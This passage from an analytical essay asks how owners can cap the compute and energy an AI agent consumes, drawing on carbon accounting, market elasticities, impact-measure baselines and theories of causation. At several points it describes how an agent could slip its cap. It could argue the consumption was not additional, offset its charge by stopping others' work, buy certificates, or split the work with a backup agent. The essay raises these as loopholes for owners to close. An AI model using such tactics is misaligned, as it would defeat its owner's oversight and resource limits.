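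A refund should go back into the budget only to the extent that the resources it covers were not used. If A cancels an order before C starts work, the full amount can go back. If C has already used half of the order's GPU-hours and refunds everything to keep the customer happy, half of the charge should stay.

### How much of the machinery an energy figure covers

An owner who cares about energy can't rely on prices, because a dollar buys different amounts of electricity in different places. The owner can measure energy directly instead, but the result depends on how much of the equipment the meter covers.

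*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, including 0.14 Wh used by the AI chips. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 132 published estimates of the energy AI systems use per task and records which parts each estimate includes.

| Part | Google's figure (Wh per prompt) | Estimates that count it, out of 132 |
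|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 127 |
| Other processors and memory | 0.06 | 112 |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | 0.02 | 1, and 17 partly or approximately |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 94, and 11 approximately |
| Making the hardware | left out | 0 |

The full system uses about 1.72 times as much energy as the chips. If each chip in the archive job draws 0.7 kilowatts, the job's 100 GPU-hours use 70 kWh at the chips and about 120 kWh in total. The job therefore stays within a 100 kWh cap if the cap counts only the chips' energy, but exceeds it if the cap covers the full system.

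The factor of 1.72 may not suit other data centres. Elsworth and colleagues also calculate a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which covers only the chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Bahi multiplied that figure by 1.72 and got 0.17 Wh, well short of 0.24 Wh, because the factor can't correct for machines that are busier than average.

A median is also the wrong figure for a cap. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the average. But a cap limits the total, which includes those prompts. Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably give too low a total, especially for agents, whose requests tend to be long.

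### Energy on long tasks

Measurements of agents at work give much higher figures. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports power readings taken every second while agents on a local machine worked on power-system problems. Twelve attempts used between 42 and 102 Wh each, with a median of 79 Wh. The median is about 330 times Google's figure for a prompt, although the hardware is so different that the comparison is loose. One successful attempt took 177 minutes. The machine drew nearly constant power while it worked, so the length of a run was enough to estimate its energy use.

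Bahi estimates that an agent running in a data centre uses 150 Wh per delegated task, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, compared with 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer. The agent figures are based on two people's logs of their own usage and on assumed energy use per token. No provider has published measurements for its leading agents.

Much of the uncertainty comes from text that the agent reads again. The model usually receives the whole history of the task at every step, and the provider caches part of the processing to avoid repeating it. Simon Couch, an analyst in Bahi's database, estimates 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 per million read for the first time and 39 per million read from the cache. A run that writes 20,000 tokens, reads 100,000 new ones and takes 2 million from the cache would then use 39 + 39 + 78 = 156 Wh. Another analyst varies the energy of a cached token from 1%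 to 25% of that of a new one, which would put the same run between 86 and 273 Wh.

The software around a model also affects what a task consumes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of steps in which each step needs only the result of the one before. With 100 steps that each produce 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 100,000 tokens in total if the software passes on only the latest result, and about 5 million if it sends the whole history every time.

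### Tools, checks and failed attempts

Counting only the model's tokens leaves out work done elsewhere in the run. Liu and Li point out that each tool use adds a description of the tool, a transfer of data and the return of the result to the model. Zhao and colleagues charge separately for model calls, input and output text, memory operations, tools and checks. But in one of their experiments, an automatic program checks intermediate results, and they don't charge for it as a model call. That is reasonable if the program is tiny. The equivalent in the archive job would be the volunteers' checking.

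Adding agents to supervise other agents can raise consumption considerably. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides a task among a manager, an executor and an auditor. This raised Qwen's average use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task but lowered Opus's. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) reports measurements of GPUs, CPUs and memory during software work. Energy use generally rose as the arrangement of agents became more complex.

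Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a measurement because an owner who looks only at finished work never sees them. In *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on laptops and similar devices, the larger of two models used an average of 0.35 Wh per failed question in one test, and the smaller used 0.10 Wh. Ten such failures by the larger model would use 3.5 to 7% of a typical laptop battery.

Siraj and Barbati divide the resources used by failed attempts among the tasks that succeed, which is a good way to compare models. But a cap on a single job has to be checked against the total that job actually used. If B fails twice and then succeeds, using 10 GPU-hours each time, its account should show 30 GPU-hours, even if an average run takes 15.

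## Consumption assigned to an agent and consumption it changes

The archive job may not have caused everything its helpers used, although every total so far is based on the assumption that it did. If A had never placed its order, C might have rented the same machines to another customer for the same 40 hours, and total computing use would have been the same. Carbon accountants deal with this by keeping two kinds of account. An attributional account divides an existing total among the actors connected with it. A consequential account estimates how much an action changes the total.

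### Dividing a total or estimating a change

Let *E* be the total that a system consumes or emits in some period. An attributional method is a rule that gives every actor *i* a share *a*ᵢ, preferably so that the shares add up:

Σ *a*ᵢ = *E*.

A consequential method takes an action *x* and estimates

Δ(*x*) = *E*(with *x*) − *E*(without *x*).

Gillenwater (2025), in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting*, compares the two, using "allocational" where most authors write "attributional":

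| | Attributional | Consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much of the total belongs to this actor? | How much does this action change the total? |
| Boundary | the sources that a rule assigns to the actor | every process that the action alters, wherever it is |
| Comparison | the same actor in an earlier period | the same period without the action |
| Rate for shared electricity | the average of all plants on the grid | the rate of the plants that run more or less as a result |

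A consequential boundary can be narrower or wider than an attributional one. In Gillenwater's example, somebody replaces an oil boiler with a heat pump. The consequential account leaves out the building superintendent's drive to work, because the replacement doesn't change it. It would include the extra fuel a distant power station burns to run the pump.

The two methods can give very different figures for the same work. Suppose C keeps on all day a machine that draws 0.7 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. The machine works 10 hours for A and 10 for another customer, then idles for 4, so it uses 15.6 kWh. An attributional account that splits this equally between the two customers gives A 7.8 kWh. Without A's order, the machine would have idled for those 10 hours and used 4 kWh instead of 7, so the consequential figure is 3 kWh.

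The other customer's consequential figure is also 3 kWh. That leaves 9.6 kWh that neither order affects, because C keeps the machine on regardless. Consequential figures usually don't add up to the total. This is a problem for an owner who wants to divide a cap among several agents, because budget conservation works by adding up what each agent uses.

### A data centre beside a wind farm

*Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards?*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a case where emissions rise but an attributional account doesn't show it. A firm builds a data centre next to an existing wind farm, takes the wind farm off the grid and connects it to the data centre. All the data centre's electricity now comes from wind, so its account shows zero emissions. But other plants have to replace the power that the wind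 farm's previous customers have lost.

In a hypothetical example, the existing customers use 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour. At first, 100 MWh comes from the wind farm and 900 MWh from gas plants, which emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh.

| | Data centre's account (tonnes) | Other customers' accounts (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | none | 360 | 360 |
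| After | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The accounts correctly add up to the 400 tonnes that the gas plants emit, but they assign the 40 extra tonnes that the data centre caused to customers who had no part in them.

Counting emissions further along the supply chain wouldn't include those 40 tonnes either, because the gas plants don't supply the data centre at any tier. Gillenwater notes that some accountants extend a company's boundary to extremes to try to capture every effect of a decision. Much of the extra work then goes into measuring sources that the decision doesn't affect.

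An agent can do the same thing with computing. Suppose agent A's owner has efficient machines that other agents already use. If A takes them over and the other agents move to older machines that draw twice as much power, the energy assigned to A is low, but the owner's electricity bill rises.

### Electricity certificates

Most data centres draw electricity from a grid, where nobody can trace it from a particular plant to a particular customer. Companies following the 2015 guidance for Scope 2, the category for purchased energy, therefore report under two methods wherever contracts give them the information.

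The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emission rate of its local grid. The market-based method uses the emission rates of the plants the company has contracts with. A contract can be just a certificate. A wind farm gets one certificate for each MWh it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. Whoever buys the certificate may claim to have used that clean MWh. For consumption without a contract, the method uses the residual rate, which is the grid's average emission rate after removing generation that someone has already claimed.

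Avila, He and colleagues (2025), in *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization*, write these methods as formulas. Suppose a company uses *l* MWh and holds certificates for *m* of them, all from plants with no emissions. If the grid generates *G* MWh, emits *E* tonnes and has sold certificates for *M* MWh, then:

location-based emissions = (*E*/*G*) × *l*

market-based emissions = (*E*/(*G* − *M*)) × (*l* − *m*)

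A hypothetical grid generates 300 MWh from wind and 700 MWh from gas, which emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. The grid emits 280 tonnes in total, an average of 0.28 tonnes per MWh. One company uses 100 MWh and buys 100 certificates, and nobody else buys any.

| Method | The company (tonnes) | Everyone else (tonnes) | Sum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 28 | 252 | 280 |
| Market-based, others use the residual rate | 0 | 280 | 280 |
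| Market-based, others use the grid average | 0 | 252 | 252 |

Generation is the same in every row, so the certificates have cut the company's account by 28 tonnes without any change at a power station. Those 28 tonnes move to everyone else's accounts if they switch to the residual rate of 0.311, but go uncounted if they keep using the average. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the planned revision would stop companies from using the grid average in market-based accounts. Lott, Silverman and Ratner had recommended the underlying principle in *Revising the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (2023), that the emissions allocated to all users should add up to the system's total.

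Certificates may still lead to more wind power, because they bring wind farms extra income. Resources argues that they do, but that it is very hard to know how much. It cites an estimate by the Clean Energy Buyers Association that corporate buyers drove as much as 41% of US investment in renewable energy between 2014 and 2024. "Drove" is a consequential claim because it assumes that the investment wouldn't have happened without those buyers, and a count of contracts can't establish that.

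The location-based method is hard to manipulate, but it has the opposite weakness of giving a company no credit for paying for a new plant. NewClimate Institute (2026), writing about technology companies' supply chains, notes that a company that helps suppliers sign long-term contracts for new solar or wind plants may report the same location-based emissions as one that only buys certificates.

### Matching by hour and region

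Under current rules, a company can cover the electricity it uses at midnight with certificates for solar power generated at noon. Lott and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that companies with contracts for "100% renewable" electricity still draw 20 to 50% of their annual supply from the regional grid, because the plants they contract with often don't generate when the companies need power.

GHG Protocol consulted on stricter rules for using electricity certificates between October 2025 and January 2026. Large organisations would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and the electricity would have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver it to them. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night, and buys certificates for 200 MWh of solar power. Under the current rules, it reports zero emissions. Under hourly matching, it could use only half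 of its certificates, and at a residual rate of 0.4 tonnes per MWh it would report 40 tonnes for the night.

Smaller organisations would be exempt. Companies without hourly meters could estimate their consumption from a standard daily pattern, and a "legacy clause" would protect existing long-term contracts.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 people and organisations who rated hourly matching gave it little or no support, while 22% supported it.

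| Group | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit groups | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Universities and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All respondents | 909 | 22% | 70% |

The respondents chose to reply, and almost half of them were companies. Firms that would have to buy hourly data oppose the rule and firms that would sell it support it, so I wouldn't read much into the overall percentage.

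Supporters most often argued that hourly matching reflects how a grid works, because solar panels cannot power a data centre at night. Many also expected it to raise the price of clean power when it is scarce, which would reward batteries and plants that run around the clock. Among opponents, 87% feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily, and 86% objected to the cost and paperwork. Some argued that a market-based account records what a company bought, so it needs no physical link to what the company used.

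In April 2026, more than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon and General Motors, asked GHG Protocol to make the stricter rules optional (Insurance Journal, 2026). John Powers of Schneider Electric argued that the rules ignore the value of pooling demand from a wide area to get a new project built (quoted in ESG Today, *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol that Proposed Scope 2 Accounting Changes Will Slow Corporate Energy Transition*).

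Models of the electricity system partly support the case for hourly matching. Princeton Engineering describes a study in which annual matching did almost nothing to reduce long-term US emissions, while hourly matching was the only strategy tested that consistently reduced them. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* also finds that hourly matching can cut emissions, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions about policy, region and technology. Some critics add that GHG Protocol's version does not require companies to buy from new plants, so they could simply compete for power from existing ones.

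Resources calls the whole argument about accuracy a red herring, because an attributional account allocates emissions and doesn't measure them. This goes slightly too far, since a claim to have used noon's solar power at midnight is false, while a claim to have used it at noon may be true. But Resources is right that a more accurate claim doesn't show that emissions have fallen. Much of the dispute comes from judging an attributional rule by its consequences.

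The GHG Protocol hasn't settled this question. In July 2026 its standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, each reflecting a different view of how buying clean power reduces emissions. The next consultation is planned for 2027, as part of the consultation on the combined corporate standard. Even so, Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reports that new rules from the SBTi, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

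### What one more unit adds

A consequential account of electricity needs the marginal emission rate, which is the change in the whole grid's emissions when somebody uses one more MWh. Avila and colleagues at Meta calculate it for a small model grid in which a data centre uses 45 MWh an hour. A clean plant supplies 15 of them and a fossil plant, which emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, supplies 30. The clean plant is cheaper and could produce more, but the line from it to the data centre is full.

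The grid emits 27 tonnes an hour, so the average rate is 0.6 tonnes per MWh. The marginal rate is 1.8 tonnes per MWh, twice the fossil plant's own rate, because serving one more MWh without overloading the full line requires the fossil plant to produce 2 MWh more and the clean plant 1 MWh less. Electricity spreads over every available path, so extra power from the fossil plant also puts some load on that line.

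Multiplying the marginal rate of 1.8 tonnes per MWh by the data centre's 45 MWh gives 81 tonnes, three times the 27 tonnes the grid emits. Avila and colleagues make the total match by assigning −54 tonnes to the transmission lines. But the 81 tonnes still aren't the effect of the data centre as a whole, since closing it would cut emissions by only 27 tonnes. A marginal rate that is right for a small change can be badly wrong for a large one.

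A similar calculation applies to markets. When A rents a GPU-hour, it raises the price very slightly, so suppliers offer a little more and other customers use a little less. Total consumption rises only by the extra amount supplied.

Let *S* be the amount that suppliers offer at price *p*, *D* the amount that other customers want, and *z* the amount that A buys. The price settles where

*S*(*p*) = *D*(*p*) + *z*.

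Write *S*′ and *D*′ for the change in supply and in other customers' demand when the price rises by a dollar. *D*′ is negative. If A buys one more unit and the price rises by *h*, the market balances again when *S*′*h* = *D*′*h* + 1, so *h* = 1/(*S*′ − *D*′). Output therefore rises by

*S*′*h* = *S*′/(*S*′ − *D*′).

Economists usually work with elasticities, the percentage changes in quantity when the price rises by 1%. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by price over quantity turns it into

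εs/(εs + |εd|),

where εs is the elasticity of supply and εd that of demand. The rest of the unit, |εd|/(εs + |εd|), comes from other customers who use less. Suppose that all 100 GPU-hours of the archive job come from one rental market:

| Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand (size) | Added per unit | GPU-hours added | GPU-hours displaced | Added use against a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
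| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 | 75 | 25 | over |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 25 | 75 | within |

The job, the machines and the logs are the same in both rows. Whether the job stays within a consequential cap depends on two numbers about other people's behaviour.

Those numbers also depend on how far ahead the owner looks. Data centres take a long time to build, so the short-run elasticity of supply is low, but over several years higher prices lead to more building. The same job could therefore be within the cap if the owner looks one month ahead but over it if the owner looks five years ahead.

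The formula assumes a small purchase in a competitive market where prices move freely. A cloud company with fixed prices and a waiting list displaces customers by making them wait. The formula also doesn't account for what displaced customers do next. They may move to older machines that use more electricity for the same work.

### When supply is fixed

If suppliers can't offer any more at any price, εs is 0 and so is the result. Every chip runs at full capacity whether or not A buys anything, so A's 100 GPU-hours add nothing to the world's consumption of computing, and other users get 100 fewer.

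In the short run, limiting A in this market would not reduce the total use of chips or electricity, because somebody else would use the same hours. An owner might still limit A to control costs, since the owner pays the usual bill for A's hours and may pay more if supply is tight.

For an owner who wants to limit what A can do, the figure of zero added consumption is dangerously misleading, because A has still had 100 GPU-hours of work done for its purposes. An agent that outbid every other customer of a full data centre would control all of its computing capacity, and its added consumption would still be zero. A limit on what an agent can do has to count all the resources the agent controls, even if it took all of them from other users.

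A's purchase also affects the users it displaces. If a hospital's scans wait while A builds an index, a figure for added GPU-hours leaves out that delay. The owner could report displaced use next to added use, but in a single market the two always sum to the amount A bought, which is the attributional figure of 100 GPU-hours.

### The biofuel dispute

The best-known case of a consequential estimate overturning an attributional one is American corn ethanol. Earlier studies counted the emissions from farming, refining and burning, and subtracted the carbon that the corn takes from the air as it grows. On that basis, ethanol emitted about 20% less than petrol.

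*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (Timothy Searchinger and colleagues, 2008) examined the effects of using corn for ethanol instead of food and animal feed. Prices rise, and farmers around the world plough up forest and grassland to grow more. This indirect land-use change releases carbon from the soil and plants. The study spread that release over 30 years of ethanol production and found that ethanol emitted 93% more greenhouse gas than petrol. Ethanol use would take 167 years to offset the carbon from the cleared land.

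They estimated emissions at 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel for petrol and 74 for ethanol without land-use change, with land-use change adding 104. Ethanol therefore emits more than petrol if land-use change adds more than 18 grams. Later estimates were both above and below that threshold. Thomas Hertel and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, estimated 27 grams with a model that allowed more for rising yields, falling food consumption and the animal feed that ethanol plants produce as a by-product. California's air regulator used 30 grams in 2009 and 19.8 from 2015. Melissa Scully and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States*, estimated about 4.

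The next table repeats the 2008 calculation with each of these figures, changing nothing else. The later studies also revised the other figures, so the last column doesn't show those studies' conclusions.

| Estimate of land-use change | Grams per megajoule | Ethanol in total | Compared with petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 74 | 20% lower |
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | 178 | 93% higher |
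| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 | 101 | 10% higher |
| California, 2015 | 19.8 | 93.8 | 2% higher |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | about 4 | 78 | 15% lower |

The estimates have not fallen steadily. In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), Tyler Lark and colleagues used records of how American farmers had used their land, and concluded that corn ethanol was probably at least 24% worse than petrol.

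Much of the disagreement is about the same quantities as in the elasticity formula, namely how much extra corn farmers grow when the price rises and how much less other people use. The rest is about which land farmers clear, how much carbon it holds, and how many years of fuel production the carbon release should be spread over. Spreading the release estimated in 2008 over 100 years instead of 30 would by itself reduce 104 grams to 31.

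Leaving out land-use change, as the older method did, amounts to estimating it at zero, which is lower than almost every published estimate, so the omission did not make that method safer. The dispute is good evidence that indirect effects can matter more than direct ones. But it is also good evidence against putting such a figure into a cap, since the highest estimate in the table is 26 times the lowest one above zero.

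### Which account a cap should use

An owner who enforces a cap needs a number that somebody can check. C can supply logs for its 40 GPU-hours, and an auditor can compare them with the machines' electricity use, but no logs exist for the case in which A never placed the order. Gillenwater points out that a consequential estimate contains a prediction even after the event, because the alternative never happened, and that the result depends on which alternative the accountant chooses.

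The agent may also know better than anyone else what would have happened without it, and it has an interest in the answer. If A has 100 GPU-hours on its account and a cap of 50, it only has to argue that other customers would have used half of those hours anyway. That argument would be plausible in most rental markets, and the owner would have trouble refuting it.

Attributional accounts allow a different kind of evasion. Gillenwater warns that a company can lower its own inventory while raising global emissions, as the data centre does with the wind farm. An agent with a carbon cap could do this by buying certificates. A cap on GPU-hours is much harder to evade this way, as long as the account records physical use and ignores contracts about who may claim it. If C offered to sell A a certificate that C's machines would have been running anyway, A's owner should not accept it as a reduction.

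So a cap on the resources an agent can cause to be consumed should use attributional figures. Consequential estimates are more useful for choosing between plans that both fit within the cap. Suppose C can build the index on machines that would otherwise idle tonight, or in a full data centre tomorrow. Both plans use 40 GPU-hours, so they count equally against the cap. With the power figures for C's machine above, tonight's plan adds 12 kWh of electricity. Tomorrow's adds none, but it delays 40 GPU-hours of other customers' work. A consequential estimate can at least show the owner that the choice is between using more electricity and delaying other customers.

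A rough estimate is also enough to flag actions that should require the owner's approval, such as introducing two firms that may build a data centre together. A's attributional account might include only the few seconds of computing used to write the introduction.

### Reporting both

If the two figures answer different questions, a company can publish both and keep them apart. Gillenwater, who co-founded the GHG Management Institute, a non-profit that trains carbon accountants, proposes replacing the single corporate inventory with four statements:

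- a physical inventory with a narrow boundary, which uses location-based figures for electricity
- a statement of interventions, which estimates the emissions that the company's actions have avoided
- indicators of technological change that aren't in tonnes, such as a carmaker's share of electric vehicles
- a rough analysis of the whole value chain, which the company uses to find large sources and updates only after major changes to its structure.

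Gillenwater's main reason is that no single number can serve for accountability, tracking progress and recognising useful actions outside the company. Adding avoided emissions to an inventory also produces a total with no clear meaning, because part of it compares this year with last year and part compares this year with a hypothetical version of the same year.

GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 White Paper* (2025), a working draft, proposes a similar structure for reporting. A company would publish a physical inventory and, separately, one or more statements about the effects of its actions and contracts. These statements would have to include significant harmful effects, such as emissions that move elsewhere when the company cuts its own. Without this requirement, a company would probably report only the actions that make it look good.

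Gillenwater would treat buying a certificate as an intervention, so the buyer would have to estimate what the purchase changed. In December slides for its working group, GHG Protocol (2025) instead proposed giving contracts their own inventory on the attributional side. A company could then still report zero emissions by buying certificates that changed nothing, though readers would also see its physical emissions. In July guidance, GHG Protocol (2026) tells early adopters to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of actions "without netting between categories".

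Parsons (2026), in *Lessons for Scope 2 Greenhouse Gas Emissions Accounting from the Debate over Non-GAAP Earnings and the SEC's Regulation G*, draws on a precedent from company finance, the American rule for profit figures that depart from standard accounting. A company that publishes such a figure must also give the closest standard one and show how to get from one to the other.

For the archive job, A's owner could keep one statement that assigns 100 GPU-hours to the job and another that estimates how much of that was extra. With the elasticities above, the second statement would estimate that the job added between 25 and 75 GPU-hours and displaced the rest. The cap would apply to the 100 assigned GPU-hours. If A claimed that its index would save historians 60 GPU-hours of searching next year, the owner would record the claim in the second statement and not subtract the 60 from the 100.

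## Choosing what to compare with

Suppose that C and D would have used 25 of their 60 GPU-hours for another customer if A had never placed its order. In that case, A caused 75 of the archive job's 100 GPU-hours. If C and D would have used all 60 anyway, A caused 40, and if they would have used none, A caused all 100. The amount A caused is therefore undefined until someone chooses a baseline, which is the situation to compare the result with.

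People who design impact measures face the same choice, because they score an agent by how far the world now differs from a baseline world. Their work is useful here mainly because it shows which bad incentives each baseline creates.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They apply these baselines to states of the world, but the definitions also work for consumption. Let *E*(*T*, *k*) be the total on everyone's meters at time *T* if A takes its first *k* steps and then does nothing. Suppose A actually takes *n* steps.

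- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. A's charge is *E*(*T*, *n*) − *E*(0, 0), which is everything that anyone has used since then.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. A's charge is *E*(*T*, *n*) − *E*(*T*, 0).
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest step. A's charge builds up as it works. Step *k* adds *E*(*T*, *k*) − *E*(*T*, *k* − 1), or nothing if that is negative.

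If C and D also use 200 GPU-hours for other customers while the archive job runs, the four parties' meters rise by a total of 300 GPU-hours. Without A, they would have risen by 225.

| Baseline | Calculation | A's charge (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 300 − 0 | 300 |
| Inaction | 300 − 225 | 75 |
| Stepwise, comparing right after each step | A's own work only | 10 |
| Stepwise, comparing forecasts | 10 + 30 + 35 | 75 |

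The third figure is so low because B and C do their work after the step that started them. By the time C starts, the order is already part of the baseline for A's next step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. They propose comparing forecasts of what would happen with and without the step if the agent then did nothing more. By this method, A's order to C adds 35 GPU-hours, which is the 60 that C and D use for it minus the 25 they would have used anyway.

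The last row matches the inaction figure because, when the owner adds up the steps, the intermediate totals cancel and leave *E*(*T*, *n*) − *E*(*T*, 0). The two figures differ only if one of A's steps lowers consumption, because the inaction figure subtracts that saving and the stepwise figure leaves it out.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in tiny grid worlds. In one, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three penalties they tried made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would change the world. An agent with a starting-state charge of 300 GPU-hours has a similar reason to drive away C's other customers.

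In another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty made the agent lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A could offset its 75 GPU-hours by stopping 75 GPU-hours of somebody else's work. With the stepwise baseline, none of the penalties caused offsetting, because the agent gains nothing by undoing an earlier step.

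That is also the stepwise baseline's weakness. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) describes an agent that accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. Once it is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for this when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake. Similarly, if A orders an index and then finds it needs only half, cancelling the rest won't lower its stepwise charge. Under a cap, the refund rule for cancelled orders already deals with this.

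Defining "doing nothing" is harder. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Suppose A looks after a program that wastes 500 GPU-hours whenever A stops correcting it. A could then use 400 GPU-hours for any purpose and still cause less consumption than if it had done nothing.

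The experiments don't show that anyone could calculate these baselines in practice, because Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. A's owner has no such model of the market for GPU-hours.

### When somebody else would have done it

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take inaction to mean that nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that there is a real probability of the AI staying off. Their comparison has to leave out the AI's own electricity use, because the AI uses electricity whenever it is on, however little it does. Their measure therefore ignores the direct consumption that a simple resource cap counts.

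They mention in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. Similarly, if A had failed to start, its owner would have given the archive to another agent, which would have used about 100 GPU-hours. Compared with that outcome, A caused almost no additional consumption.

Stuart Armstrong also noticed a version of this problem that occurs without a restart. Suppose the owner gives the archive job to two agents, A and Z. They share the work, and each uses 50 GPU-hours, including what its helpers use. If either agent fails, the other does the whole job.

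- With both agents, the total is 100 GPU-hours.
- Without A, Z does everything and the total is 100, so A caused 0.
- Without Z, A does everything and the total is 100, so Z caused 0.
- Without either, the total is 0, so together they caused 100.

Agent A could exploit this by first spending a few GPU-hours setting up a backup. Neither agent's figure would then rise much, however large the job is. Markets can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If C had refused A's order, a rival firm would probably have accepted it, so C could also claim to have caused none of the consumption.

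Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination and have several ways of handling it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither person changes whether the victim dies, but the two together cause the death. Parfit judges the group, meaning the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. For the archive job, that group is A and Z, and their combined figure is 100.

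This works well if one owner runs both agents and can cap their combined consumption. It gives no figure for either agent alone, so it is much less useful if somebody else runs Z. The group can also include parties that used nothing. If A does all the work while Z waits in reserve, the consumption would still have happened without A, so the group includes Z.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry more generally that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others. If A has to assume that Z is off, its figure rises from 0 to 100, and so does Z's. But this fails for agents that need each other. In another of their examples, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is off and that the laser will therefore miss, so each can give the right coordinate and still count as low-impact. Together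 they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein want this result, but under a resource cap it would be a loophole.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that act. A's readiness to do the whole job, together with the scans and the machines, was enough to produce 100 GPU-hours of use, and the scans and machines alone would not have been. A is therefore a cause, and so is Z. Because the test gives only a yes or a no, a cap that relied on it would have to count all 100 GPU-hours against each of them. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also notes that most definitions of this kind leave readers to work out what counts as a "sufficient condition".

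Halpern and Judea Pearl replaced the wording with equations. In their approach, somebody first writes down a model with a variable for each relevant event. Here *A* is 1 if A takes part, *Z* is 1 if Z takes part, and *U* is 1 if the job uses 100 GPU-hours. Since either agent is enough,

*U* = max(*A*, *Z*).

All three variables are actually 1. To find out whether A's taking part was a cause of the consumption:

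1. Look for a change to the other variables that would make the result depend on A. Setting *Z* to 0 does this, because *U* is then 1 if *A* is 1 and 0 if *A* is 0.
2. Check that this change doesn't remove the result by itself. With *Z* = 0 and *A* = 1, *U* is still 1.

A's participation passes both tests, so it was a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed in step 1. For A, *k* is 1 and the degree is 1/2, which would attribute 50 GPU-hours to it. Z's degree is also 1/2.

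This looks like the right answer, but the degrees don't always add up to 1. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before any of the other six votes is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6 and the eleven degrees add up to 11/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, so their degrees add up to 6. Shapley shares, which come from game theory, do always add up to the total.

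The next table compares the methods. In the second case, the work goes ahead only if both agents take part.

| Method | Either agent is enough | Both agents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the agent's own absence | 0 each | 100 each |
| Assume that the other agent is off | 100 each | 0 each |
| Judge the smallest group | 100 for the pair | 100 each |
| Necessary part of a sufficient set | 100 each | 100 each |
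| Degree of responsibility | 50 each | 100 each |

The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. In a model that records only who threw, both throws are causes. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Her degree of responsibility is still 1/2, because one change is needed before the result depends on her throw: Billy must not throw.

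Even that figure depends on the model ruling out an odd possibility, that Billy throws accurately and somehow misses. If the model allows it, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy with no changes, and the degree is 1.

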